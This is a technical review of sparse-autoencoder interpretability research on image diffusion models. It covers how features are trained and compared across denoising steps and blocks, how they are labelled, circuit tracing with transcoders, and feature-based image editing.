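The successive activations of one patch during denoising are related but not identical. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yeung and colleagues found that activations from the first 10 to 15 steps form one group and those from the remaining steps form another. Within the second group, activations differ mainly in scale. After normalisation, using the activation from about ten steps earlier as a prediction explained 57% of the variance.

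Guidance doubles the data again because the model runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. Yeung and colleagues recorded and steered only the prompted run. Surkov and colleagues had only one run per step to record because they trained their SAEs on SDXL Turbo without guidance. They later succeeded in subtracting a feature from SDXL's unprompted run, which suggests that the two runs share at least some directions.

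Before training, researchers often rescale the activations. Squared error gives large values more weight, so if activations at one step are ten times as large as at another, the same relative error counts a hundred times as much at the first step. Yeung and colleagues rescale each channel separately at each step, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean also removes the constant offset. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trains one SAE on several blocks and divides each block's activations by a single number based on their average length. This makes the blocks comparable in size but leaves the differences between steps.

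### Training on SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues trained one TopK SAE per block and shared it across all grid positions. They closely followed Gao and colleagues' method, rescaling the decoder directions to length 1 after each update and using up to 256 dead features in the auxiliary loss. Each training batch held 4,096 activations. To choose $k$, they increased it while keeping the number of features at 5,120, and reconstruction improved with each increase. Their early SAEs had $k = 10$, and the ones they call their best have $k = 160$.

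Raising $k$ from 10 to 160 greatly changes what the method assumes. An estimate from compressed sensing is that recovering a typical code takes $2k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions, which is about 125 at $k = 10$ and about 1,109 at $k = 160$. The activations have 1,280 dimensions, so at $k = 160$ even an ideal solver would have little room to spare, and an SAE's encoder would have less. The larger $k$ gives better reconstructions but less reason to think that the features in each code are the right ones.

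To see how much the reconstruction error matters, Surkov and colleagues replaced one block's update with the SAE's reconstruction while the model generated images from 100 prompts, then compared these images with the originals. The table shows their results for 5,120 features and $k = 10$. The pixel difference is the sum over the three colour channels and can reach 765. LPIPS measures visual difference using another network's activations and is 0 for identical images.

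| Block | Explained variance | Mean pixel difference | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 73.7% | 65.0 | 0.258 |
| mid.0 | 58.8% | 44.0 | 0.163 |
| up.0.0 | 64.2% | 42.1 | 0.162 |
| up.0.1 | 67.1% | 39.8 | 0.145 |

The block with the highest explained variance, down.2.1, also had the largest change in its images. Explained variance measures how much an SAE misses, but not whether the rest of the network uses the missing part. A small error in a block that controls composition can move everything in the picture, so a reconstruction check should include running the generator. In a similar test on PixArt, Huang and colleagues inserted the reconstructed activations, measured how well the model still predicted noise, and report a loss comparable to the unmodified model's.

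### Transfer to more steps and to SDXL

Surkov and colleagues trained only on one-step generation, where the input is always pure noise. They then applied their $k = 160$ SAEs, without further training, to SDXL Turbo running in four steps and to SDXL base running in 20. They report that explained variance stayed high throughout in both cases. The codes settled quickly, and most of the active features then stayed much the same from one step to the next.

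Directions learned from one-step SDXL Turbo, such as the one for tiger texture, could also steer images from SDXL over 25 steps. Starting an edit later in the run preserved more of the original image, and features from up.0.1 began to work later than those from down.2.1. Directions learned from one-step Flux-schnell worked on the same model in four steps and on the related Flux-dev in 25, although there the researchers had to add the direction to the output of every layer from 18 onwards.

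This is evidence that at least some directions keep their meaning as noise falls. SDXL Turbo is a distilled copy of SDXL and probably kept many of its directions, which helps explain why the SAEs transfer from Turbo to SDXL. Distillation less easily explains the transfer to later denoising steps, since the SAEs weren't trained on activations from half-finished images. But high explained variance at $k = 160$ doesn't show that each feature responds to the same thing at every step, and the steering results across many steps are mostly chosen examples.

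### Separate and pooled dictionaries

If directions do change during denoising, the simplest answer is to train a separate SAE at each step. Writing $a_t$ for the activation at step $t$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat a_t = W_t z_t + b_t$$

with a different dictionary $W_t$ each time. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used separate SAEs in this way. Each dictionary can fit the noise level it is for, with no compromise between early and late steps. But feature 300 at one step has no connection with feature 300 at the next, so anyone who wants to follow a concept through the run must first match features between dictionaries. It is also expensive. Covering four blocks and 50 steps would take 200 SAEs.

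The opposite choice is to train one SAE on activations pooled from all the steps, so that $W$ and $b$ no longer depend on $t$. SAeUron, a method for erasing concepts, does this for one block. Feature 300 then has the same decoder direction at every step, so it is easy to plot when the feature is active. But a single SAE is worse at fitting any factor whose direction changes during denoising, as in the example of fur.

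### Adjusting for the timestep

TIDE keeps one dictionary but adjusts the activation before encoding it:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes a scale and a shift for every channel from the timestep. Diffusion transformers do the same in their adaptive layer normalisation, and Huang and colleagues initialise the network with PixArt's weights for that operation. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 4 at a noisy step, but mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at a late one. At the noisy step, a scale of −0.75, which multiplies the channel by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and a shift of −0.5 give it the same mean and standard deviation as at the late step, so the encoder can use the same weights for both.

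The timestep adjustment made training converge faster and reduced the error on new images. Without patch sampling, it cut the mean squared error by about 17%, from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and raised the cosine similarity from 0.935 to 0.944. With patch sampling, it cut the error by 19% but raised the cosine similarity only from 0.962 to 0.964. Patch sampling alone raised the cosine similarity more, from 0.935 to 0.962. The 2025 version of *TIDE* calls the improvements from the adjustment slight, which seems fair at least for the cosine similarity.

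The high cosine similarities are weak evidence that the codes are sparse enough to interpret. These SAEs have 73,728 features for activations of 4,608 numbers, with a stated sparsity of 5%. If that is the share of features active on a token, about 3,700 are active at once. Even randomly chosen, that many directions can span 80% of the space, so an SAE could easily reconstruct the activations well without finding any of the model's factors.

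TIDE uses the same dictionary at every step, so its features stay comparable across steps. Rescaling channels can correct for a channel that grows or shrinks as noise falls, but a factor that moves to a quite different direction will still need another feature.

### Learning from whole trajectories

Yeung and colleagues wanted each feature to span all the steps while still showing when something changed. One option is to join the six activations they kept for each grid position into a vector of 7,680 numbers and train an SAE on that. Each feature would then have its own direction at every step, so it could follow a concept whose direction changes from step to step. But because much of each activation carries over from the one before, these features would mostly represent what persists and would give little information about when it appeared.

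Their residualized temporal SAE (ReSAE) therefore removes what a linear model can predict from the previous step. With $a_i$ the normalised activation at retained step $i$, they compute

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,5$$

where ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, gives $W_i$ and $b_i$. They fit these separately for every grid position. The SAE then trains on the vector $[a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5]$, with each part rescaled so that none dominates the loss.

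A one-dimensional case shows the effect. Let $W_i = 0.9$ and $b_i = 0$, and suppose a factor appears at step 2 with strength 1 and then follows the prediction exactly. The activations over the six steps are

$$(0,\;0,\;1,\;0.9,\;0.81,\;0.73)$$

but the residuals are $(0,0,1,0,0,0)$. An SAE trained on the activations needs a feature that covers four steps. One trained on the residuals can describe the same event with a feature that is non-zero at a single step, and that step is when the factor appeared.

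To steer or inspect such a feature, one has to turn its decoder direction back into ordinary activations. If $v_0$ is the part of that direction for the first step and $u_i$ the part for residual $i$, with the rescaling undone, the feature's path is

$$\phi_0 = v_0, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

The matrices $W_i$ can rotate a feature's direction as well as shrink it, so the same feature can point in different directions at different steps. Neither a pooled SAE nor TIDE allows this.

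Yeung and colleagues compared ReSAE with three alternatives on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 48 to 60 active features per trajectory. Every design had 3,840 features, half the number of values in a joined trajectory. They tested reconstruction and whether a code records when a change happened. For 290 pairs of prompts, they switched from one prompt to the other at one of four known steps, then trained a linear classifier to identify the step from the difference between the codes with and without the switch. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

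| | ReSAE | Joined raw activations | Separate SAEs on residuals | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, activations | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Explained variance, residuals | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Switch step identified, all features | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Switch step identified, five features | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

ReSAE reconstructs the activations less well than the SAE on joined raw activations but captures more of what changes between steps. Its reconstruction is worse partly because a mistake in one residual affects every later activation. When given the true previous activation at each step, the linear prediction alone explained 0.67 of the variance. ReSAE's code raised this to 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the SAE on joined activations.

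The separate SAEs identify the switch best when the classifier uses every feature, partly because each of their features belongs to one step, so the features that changed already indicate when the switch happened. With only the five most informative features, the separate SAEs and ReSAE perform about equally well, and ReSAE's features can be followed through the run without any matching. Separate SAEs trained on ordinary activations, which is closer to what Tinaz and colleagues did, captured almost nothing of the residuals unless several hundred features were active per trajectory.

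ReSAE's advantage depends partly on the measure and the dictionary size. By the researchers' main measure, which uses the same linear predictions as ReSAE's training, 64% of its features have at least three fifths of their change at one transition, compared with 4% for the SAE on joined activations. With plain differences between successive steps, the gap narrows to 59% versus 37%. With the dictionary enlarged to 15,360 features, the two designs identified the switch about equally well using all features (0.35 and 0.33), although ReSAE still did better using only five features.

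The designs differ little in how well they steer images. Yeung and colleagues used the image-text model CLIP to measure how far each one moved an image towards a target prompt for the same amount of visual change. At an LPIPS distance of 0.25, the gain was 0.34 with ReSAE and 0.20 with the pooled SAE, the only clear difference. The gain was 0.25 with a dictionary trained on the first step alone and reused at all the others, much as Surkov and colleagues did. Adding the difference between the average activations of the two images, with no SAE, gave a gain of 0.32. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.15 either way, so there is no good evidence that an SAE of any design helps with this kind of edit.

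They also compared ReSAE with a TIDE-style SAE with the same number of parameters on the original diffusion transformer. The two reconstructed activations about equally well, explaining 0.59 and 0.57 of the variance. This time the sampler switched from one class of image to another at one of three steps. Using five features, the step could be identified in 62% of cases with ReSAE and 54% with the TIDE-style SAE. But early switches change the code much more than late ones, and for the TIDE-style SAE, the size of the change alone was enough to identify the step in 90% of cases. When the researchers removed this size difference by scaling every change to length 1, the two were equally accurate with five features, but ReSAE remained much more accurate with all features.

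ReSAE also can't produce a code until it has the whole trajectory, so it can't be used to identify active features halfway through a run. With five transitions, 64 grid positions and 1,280 channels, its predictors contain about 524 million weights, roughly nine times as many as the SAE. Fitting them takes under one GPU-hour, but they are specific to one layer and one set of retained steps. Yeung and colleagues studied one layer in each of two models and trained each design once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary.

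### One dictionary for several blocks

Lei and Yao's SharedSAE extends the pooled approach to different parts of the network. It uses a single dictionary of 10,240 features for all 50 steps of SDXL and for the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues chose. Activations from different blocks need not use the same directions, so each block $b$ has a small adapter in front of the encoder:

$$A_b(x) = x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,U_b V_b\,x$$

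The matrix $V_b$ reduces the activation to $r = 16$ numbers and $U_b$ expands them again. The adapter can therefore change only a small part of each activation. After the shared encoder $E$, the method adds two terms that depend on the timestep, and then keeps the 20 largest entries. Leaving out the learned biases that are the same for every block and step, the code is

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(E(A_b(\tilde x)) + p_t + q_{b,t})\big)$$

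Here $\tilde x$ is the rescaled update. The term $p_t$ makes particular features easier or harder to activate at a given step, equally in all blocks. The term $q_{b,t}$ corrects for individual blocks, and a penalty keeps it small. None of these terms affects the decoder, so a feature has the same direction in every block and at every step, apart from the rescaling.

SharedSAE left 40.0% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 49.2% for separate SAEs on SDXL Turbo, and used 28.1 million parameters instead of 104.9 million. The reduction in size is real, but the comparison of errors is weak because Lei and Yao ran the Turbo SAEs in their own one-step setting, so the two methods were reconstructing activations from different models and noise levels. The baseline also did much worse than in the original study, where Surkov and colleagues' SAEs left an average of 27.5% unexplained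 across the same four blocks at $k = 20$, with half as many features, and 41.2% even at $k = 5$. Different prompts or settings might explain this gap, but SharedSAE's apparent advantage depends on the choice of baseline.

Removing the adapters reduced the dictionary's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it spans, from 433 to 187. The timestep terms mattered less by Lei and Yao's measure. For each of eight kinds of object, they chose the ten features that best distinguished prompts with the object from prompts without it, then repeated this over a different range of denoising steps. The overlap between the two sets was 0.735 with the timestep terms and 0.720 without them, where 1 means identical sets.

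The sets were less stable when only the random starting noise changed. Their overlap was 0.525, or about seven shared features out of ten, compared with 0.737 for the one-step SAEs. Lei and Yao suggest that differences between starting points build up over 50 steps, so they average over several seeds.

A shared dictionary lets us compare blocks directly, but some of the agreement between them comes from the training loss, which includes a term that pulls each block's average code towards that of mid.0. If a feature responds to similar content in two blocks, the generator may use one factor in both, or the loss may have led the SAE to represent two factors with the same feature.

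Comparisons across time are also hard to interpret, even though the features keep the same numbers throughout. Lei and Yao tracked the five features most strongly associated with each concept and found that they changed as the image formed. In down.2.1, the overlap with the set from the start of the run fell from 0.746 to 0.485. They interpret this as one group of features taking over from another. But the decoder directions are fixed, so the same change would appear if the model kept a single factor for the concept and gradually turned its direction away from one feature and towards the next.

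## What the features in image generators represent

Training an SAE produces a numbered list of unnamed directions, or features. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the images that activate it, have another model describe those images, or turn the feature on and see what appears. All three methods can make a feature seem more coherent than it is.

### How a feature gets its label

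The simplest way to find out what a feature represents is to rank images by how strongly they activate it. Surkov and colleagues average a feature's activation over a 16×16 grid of positions, sort a large set of generated images by this average and look at the top ones. They also enlarge the grid to the size of the image and overlay it as a heat map. If a feature fires on a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo, the heat map shows whether it responds to the sloth or the tuxedo.

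Ranking images by a feature's average activation favours those where the feature covers a large area. If a feature for buttons fires at strength 10 on two positions in an image, its average is 0.08, so the image ranks below one where the feature fires at 0.2 everywhere.

A feature's top images also leave out its weak activations, which can be much less specific, as with the Arabic feature in Bricken and colleagues' language model. Surkov and colleagues' measure of specificity has the same limit, because it excludes the weaker 95% of the images on which a feature fires. For each feature, they drew ten images from the top 5% and averaged the CLIP similarity between pairs. In down.2.1, features had a mean score of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for neurons, 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images generated from the same prompt. In mid.0, features scored only slightly higher than neurons, at 0.70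 versus 0.67.

Each block has thousands of features, too many to label by hand. Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o, which takes both images and text, to label the features in down.2.1. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o some images that did not activate it, a series with increasing activation and the five strongest examples, along with copies that masked the inactive regions. They asked for a label of at most 15 words. Some labels are concrete, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", and others are vague, such as "Handling or manipulating various objects". A model told to name the common element will usually name one, whether or not the feature has a single meaning.

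To check the labels, the researchers found the 100 captions closest in meaning to each one and generated images from them. On average, the feature fired somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% in a random baseline, so the labels are informative. Where the feature didn't fire, the label may be wrong, or SDXL Turbo may have left part of the caption out of the image. GPT-4o's labels for the other three blocks were too poor to use, so this evidence covers only the block whose features are easiest to put into words.

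Tinaz and colleagues labelled features by generating images from 40,000 prompts and using three vision networks to tag the objects, locate them and trace their outlines. A feature receives an object's name if the region where it fires and the object's outline have an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. They avoided using language models as labellers because these models miscount, confuse spatial relations and describe objects that are not there, and because running them on many images costs too much.

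This method can only find things that the tagger names and that have an outline. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the door of a church, and the door takes up a tenth of the building. The feature's IoU with "church" is 0.1, so it gets a label only if the tagger lists "door" separately. Watercolour style has no outline, but a feature for it that fires over the whole picture can get the label of any object that fills more than half the frame.

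Some features seem to represent no image content. Tinaz and colleagues found features that fire only in a certain corner or along an edge, whatever the image shows. They suggest that these are artefacts of training, because TopK makes the SAE use $k$ features even when it has found fewer than $k$ meaningful ones. Surkov and colleagues found a similar feature in mid.0 that fires mostly at the image border. Another explanation is that such features reflect how the generator itself represents position, since SDXL Turbo's residual stream does contain information about grid position. Heat maps cannot distinguish the two explanations.

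### The roles of the four SDXL Turbo blocks

SDXL users already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block. Surkov and colleagues looked at the nine most active features in each of the four blocks they studied, for a prompt describing a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party.

In down.2.1, many features matched phrases of the prompt, such as the sloth, the tuxedo and the party. Suppressing one feature removed the umbrellas and tents, and suppressing another removed people from the background. The features in up.0.0 matched smaller details, such as buttons on a suit, collars and the lower jaw of an animal. Those in up.0.1 related to light, shadow, hair texture and colour. The features in mid.0 were often specific, such as one for the bottom right part of a face, but changing them had little visible effect. The researchers say this block's role remains unclear.

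Several up.0.1 features worked in both directions. Strengthening one of them shifted the colours one way between blue and orange, and suppressing it shifted them the other way. As with the programming-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the negative direction has a meaningful effect even though the SAE never uses it.

The researchers then measured these differences over many features.

| Block | Texture score | Colour distance | Pixel change where active | Pixel change elsewhere |
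|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.16 | 86.2 | 148.2 | 116.0 |
| mid.0 | 0.14 | 84.7 | 69.2 | 32.2 |
| up.0.0 | 0.18 | 86.3 | 105.3 | 38.4 |
| up.0.1 | 0.20 | 73.8 | 125.0 | 26.8 |

The texture score is the CLIP similarity between the word "texture" and an image generated from an empty prompt, with the block's whole update replaced by a single feature's direction. Photographs of real textures score 0.18 and random images 0.13. The colour distance measures how much the colours vary across the regions where a feature fires, so a low value means the feature tends to fire on particular colours. The last two columns show how much the image changed when the researchers pushed a feature strongly in the negative direction. The original table labels these columns the other way round, but according to the accompanying text, the effect is stronger inside the active area.

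The figures support the description of up.0.1 as a block for local colour and texture. Its features changed the active region 4.7 times as much as the rest of the image, compared with 1.3 times for down.2.1. Part of that difference may come from the blocks' positions in the network, because a change in down.2.1 passes through all the later attention layers, which can spread it across the image. The colour result is an average over features that vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20.6 in up.0.1, so many features in that block are no more selective for colour than features in other blocks.

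One result fits less well. In the researchers' editing benchmark, an automatic procedure that looked for features differing between two images seldom chose any from down.2.1. But both images in each pair started from the same noise and had nearly the same prompt, so features for their shared composition would be active in both, and the procedure would skip them.

### When composition and style settle

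SDXL Turbo can make an image in one step, so composition and style have to emerge at different depths of a single pass. In a model with many steps, they can also emerge at different steps. Tinaz and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps and trained separate SAEs on activations from the first, middle and last steps, taken at the bottleneck and one block on either side of it.

They first tested whether the features could predict where objects would appear. At each grid position, they converted the labels of the most active features into vectors with Word2Vec, which assigns similar vectors to words with similar uses, and averaged them. The positions whose average vector was close enough to that of a noun in the prompt formed the predicted outline for that noun. They then compared this outline with the one that the segmentation networks traced in the finished image.

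On 5,000 new prompts, features from the bottleneck in the first denoising step gave a mean intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.26. Two regions of equal size with that IoU share about 41% of their area. The bottleneck comes midway through the network, so the rough layout is readable before the first step has finished, even though the model's own estimate of the image at that step shows nothing recognisable.

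The study used the DDIM sampler, which in its usual form adds no randomness after the start, so the initial noise and the prompt together determine the final image, including its layout. The study shows that the network forms a rough version of the layout very early and represents it in a form that an SAE's encoder can extract. The score of 0.26 is hard to judge because the study reports no score for a simple guess, such as a mask over the middle of the picture.

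Predictions improved until the middle of the run and then levelled off. By the end, they were often more accurate than the outlines they were scored against, which limited their score. They also became finer. In one example, the predicted region for "church" covered the whole building halfway through the run but left out the doors and windows at the last step.

Features from the prompted run predicted the layout better than features from the unprompted run, even though the SAEs reconstructed the prompted activations less well. In the first step, SAEs with $k = 20$ explained 65.3% of the variance in the up-sampling block with the prompt and 77.7% without it.

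The researchers then changed features at the bottleneck during the early, middle or late part of the run. For ten kinds of object, they tried to move the object by adding the directions of its features in one quadrant of the image and subtracting them everywhere else. They also tried to change the style on 1,000 prompts by adding one feature at every position, either for a cartoon look, a sea-and-sand scene or a painted look.

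| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object ends up in the chosen quadrant | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Image moves closer to the target style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average gain in CLIP similarity to the style | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| LPIPS distance from the unedited image | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

An object would land in the right quadrant 25% of the time by chance, so only the early edits clearly worked. In the middle of the run, adding the features for "book" in one corner turned a teacup there into a book and left the existing large book in place. Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the style, and late ones changed only small details of texture. For style edits, the average gain is more informative than the success rate, because an edit counts as a success if the similarity rises at all, which would happen about half the time by chance.

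The stages are not perfectly comparable. For moving objects, the strength setting was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late, so the weaker edit may explain some of the drop in the middle. For style, the researchers chose features by inspecting the middle-step dictionary, then found counterparts at the other steps by comparing labels, so some early failures may come from poorly matched features. Even so, the prediction test, which does not depend on either choice, also indicates that the layout is largely fixed by the middle.

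Tinaz and colleagues could read the layout from any of their three blocks, so unlike Surkov and colleagues, they found no block that specialised strongly in composition. The two findings are compatible. Once one block has added the layout to the residual stream, later blocks can use it to compute their own updates, so a factor may be readable in far more places than those where changing it has much effect.

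### Comparing layers and architectures with photographs

*Revelio* compares layers, noise levels and architectures using real photographs from datasets with known classes. The researchers add noise to a photograph, run the generator once with an empty prompt and average each layer's activations over all positions. They train an SAE with $k = 32$ on these averages. To see whether a feature follows the classes, they take the ten images that activate it most and compute the standard deviation of their class numbers, with lower values meaning purer features.

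| Stable Diffusion 1.5 layer | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 objects | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First up-sampling block | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second up-sampling block | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| Third up-sampling block | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

The researchers interpret the bottleneck as representing coarse shape, which is enough to tell a sailing ship from an elephant. They think the second up-sampling block represents finer details that separate breeds, and the third represents textures such as grass.

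The purity measure is a weak basis for the claim about breeds. Class numbers are arbitrary, so a feature that mixes breeds 1 and 2 gets a much better score than one that mixes breeds 1 and 37. With 37 breeds numbered in order, the class numbers of ten randomly chosen images would have a standard deviation of about 10, so even the best layer's 8.59 is only a little better than chance. On Caltech-101, the chance value would be closer to 28 if all classes were equally common, so the bottleneck's 9.35 is clearly better than chance. Small classifiers trained directly on the activations provide better evidence for the difference between breeds. They identified the breed with 88.6% accuracy from the second up-sampling block and 70.0% from the bottleneck.

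The best noise level also depended on the task. Timesteps run from 0 to 1,000, with more noise at higher timesteps. The features for pet breeds were purest at timestep 25, and those for Caltech-101 were purest at timestep 200. This may be because it takes much less noise to hide the markings of a breed than the outline of a ship.

*Revelio* compares the U-Net with the original diffusion transformer. The transformer's middle blocks had its purest features, and the breed classifier reached 88.6% on block 14, the same as on the U-Net's best layer. The U-Net's bottleneck had features for animals in similar poses or positions, but the researchers found nothing comparable in the transformer. They suggest that a transformer has less built-in bias towards spatial structure. The training data also differed, because Peebles and Xie trained the transformer on ImageNet, which contains more than a hundred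 dog breeds and may have helped with breed classification.

These experiments use photographs and an empty prompt, so they show what information the network can extract from a picture. Testing whether it uses the same information to generate one requires interventions like those of Surkov and Tinaz.

### Flux features, neurons and stored activations

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) studied Flux 1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. They generated images in one step and trained an SAE with 64,000 features and $k = 64$ on the residual stream at layer 18. They compared the SAE's features with the model's MLP neurons (the units in the feed-forward part of each block) and with a dictionary made of actual activations.

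Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA) builds a dictionary from training activations, adding an activation as a new entry whenever the current dictionary reconstructs it badly. An iterative algorithm then finds a sparse combination of entries for each input, so there is no encoder to train. Building a dictionary takes minutes, and a researcher can trace each entry to the image patch it came from. ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than sparse autoencoders of similar size.

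To compare interpretability, the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that reads images, to describe each feature and then score the description. It first received the strongest examples for a feature, with the active regions painted blue, and described what they had in common. It then received one image at a time, marked the same way, and scored the description from 0 to 1. SAE features and ITDA entries scored about equally well, while neurons generally scored lower, although a few had very high scores.

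The tie between SAEs and ITDA casts doubt on the score, which may not detect an important difference between the two methods. If an activation is a sum of several factors, an ITDA entry contains all the factors present at one patch, whereas an SAE feature is supposed to isolate one. In the examples the researchers inspected themselves, ITDA entries mostly corresponded to colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often corresponded to objects such as hats and faces. A description like "red areas" can be accurate without identifying a factor that the generator uses. The researchers also warn that their pipeline may favour simple properties such as colour.

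### Concepts that generators under- or over-produce

A catalogue of features can also show what a generator's images lack. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly each feature fires on real images and on images generated from their captions. It tests Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky.

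The features do not come from any of these generators. The researchers trained their SAE, with 32,000 features, on DINOv2, a separate network that turns images into descriptive vectors and cannot generate anything. They treated the generators as black boxes. For feature $k$, with activation $\xi_k$, they compute

$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\xi_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\xi_k]\big)$$

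where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both sets. Below 0.1 the researchers call the concept suppressed, and above 0.9 exaggerated. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds.

The measure uses differences rather than ratios, so it depends on how large a feature's activations usually are. Halving the average from 1 to 0.5 gives a $\delta$ of 0.38, which counts as normal, while halving it from 10 to 5 gives a $\delta$ of 0.007, which counts as strongly suppressed.

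A low value also has several possible causes. The caption may not mention the bird feeder in the photograph, so the prompt doesn't call for one. The generator may lack any factor for bird feeders, or have one that the prompt fails to activate. It may also draw bird feeders that DINOv2 represents slightly differently from real ones. The method is useful for finding omissions across thousands of concepts that nobody thought to test, but explaining those omissions requires looking inside the generator.

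### From features to circuits

Even a complete catalogue of features would not show how one feature causes another. Suppose a feature for fur in one block and a feature for stripes in a later block both fire on tigers. The first may help to cause the second, or the word "tiger" in the prompt may cause both. Suppressing the first and checking whether the second still fires would help, but it would not show how the first affects the second. Any such effect passes through MLPs, where each SAE direction is spread over many neurons with their own nonlinearities, so the effect of one feature depends on what else is present.

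Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, address this with transcoders, which researchers had already used to trace computations in language models. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself. A transcoder instead takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, through a wide layer in which few features are active:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_{\text{mod}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

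Here $x_{\text{mod}}$ is the MLP's input after a scale and shift that depend on the timestep, as in TIDE. The transcoder can then replace the MLP, with the features as its intermediate steps. On Flux, transcoders were as accurate as SAEs or slightly more accurate at a given sparsity.

To trace what caused a particular feature to fire, the researchers run the model once on a prompt and record everything. They then replace each MLP in the relevant blocks with its transcoder plus the recorded error, and freeze the attention weights and the scaling inside each normalisation. With the set of active features also fixed, the target feature's value before the ReLU is exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors and the model's inputs, plus a constant. An earlier feature $i$ contributes

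$$A_i = z_i\,(g \odot \text{gate})^\top f_i$$

where $f_i$ is its decoder direction, $g$ is the gradient of the target with respect to the residual stream after that block and the gate is the factor by which the block multiplies its MLP's output. If $z_i$ is 2 and the product of the remaining terms is 0.3, the feature adds 0.6 to the target. Repeating this for the most important sources gives a graph of causes. Flux processes text and image tokens in separate streams joined by attention, so the graph can also follow an influence from a word to a patch. One graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100 processor.

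The graphs reproduced a known pattern, in which the prompt drives early denoising steps and the developing image drives later ones. They also helped with interventions. One test targeted the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. With the same limit on changes, changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they fired together with the target. Annotators judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced them, although half of the ten blind experiments had only one human annotator. The colour result also held on Flux-dev and was in the same direction on SD3.5-medium, where the only judge was a vision-language model.

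Mazur and colleagues chose their case studies by inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, then keeping those that suggested a hypothesis they could test. Their successes therefore show that the method can find useful causes, but not how often its graphs are right. The graphs also cover only the first 16 of Flux's 57 blocks. Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph can show that information moved from the word "red" to a patch of the image, but not why the patch attended to that word.

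## Using features to edit and erase image content

A user who has found a feature for tiger stripes might use it to put stripes on a horse or to stop a generator from drawing tigers. A good label doesn't guarantee that the feature will work for either purpose. An edit only has to work on one image, and the user can adjust its strength until the result looks right, while erasure has to work automatically on every prompt that would produce the unwanted content, without damaging the rest of the picture.

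### Two ways to change a feature

The simpler operation is steering as described earlier, with strength $\alpha$ and decoder direction $d_i$:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_i$$

The strength doesn't depend on whether the feature is already active, so a user can add stripes where there were none.

The other operation passes the activation through the SAE and rescales one entry of the code on the way:

$$z_i' = m\,z_i, \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{pre}}$$

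With $m = 0$ the feature disappears, and with a negative $m$ it changes sign. Since all the other entries stay the same, the result equals $\hat x + (m-1)\,z_i\,d_i$, where $\hat x$ is the SAE's ordinary reconstruction. The generator therefore loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, even if $m = 1$. Adding the error $x - \hat x$ back avoids this loss and gives

$$x' = x + (m-1)\,z_i\,d_i$$

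This is the first operation with a strength proportional to the feature's current activation. It changes nothing where the feature is inactive, so it is convenient for erasing content but can't add anything new. If $z_i = 3$, then $m = 0$ subtracts 3 times the decoder direction, which is exactly the feature's contribution. With $m = -10$, it subtracts 33 times the direction, or eleven times the feature's contribution.

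### Transferring features between images

Surkov and colleagues built the RIEBench benchmark to measure the effect of feature edits. The prompts in each pair differ in one respect, such as whether the animal is a pig or a bunny, and a segmentation model outlines the animal in each image. The method ranks features by how much larger their share of the total code is inside one outline than inside the other. It then regenerates the second image, subtracting some of that image's features and adding some from the first.

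The benchmark has 296 image pairs covering nine kinds of edit. The researchers started with 50 pairs of each kind and kept those where both images showed everything relevant and the outlines were accurate. This filtering makes the effect of the features easier to see, but it leaves out difficult cases that would come up in real editing.

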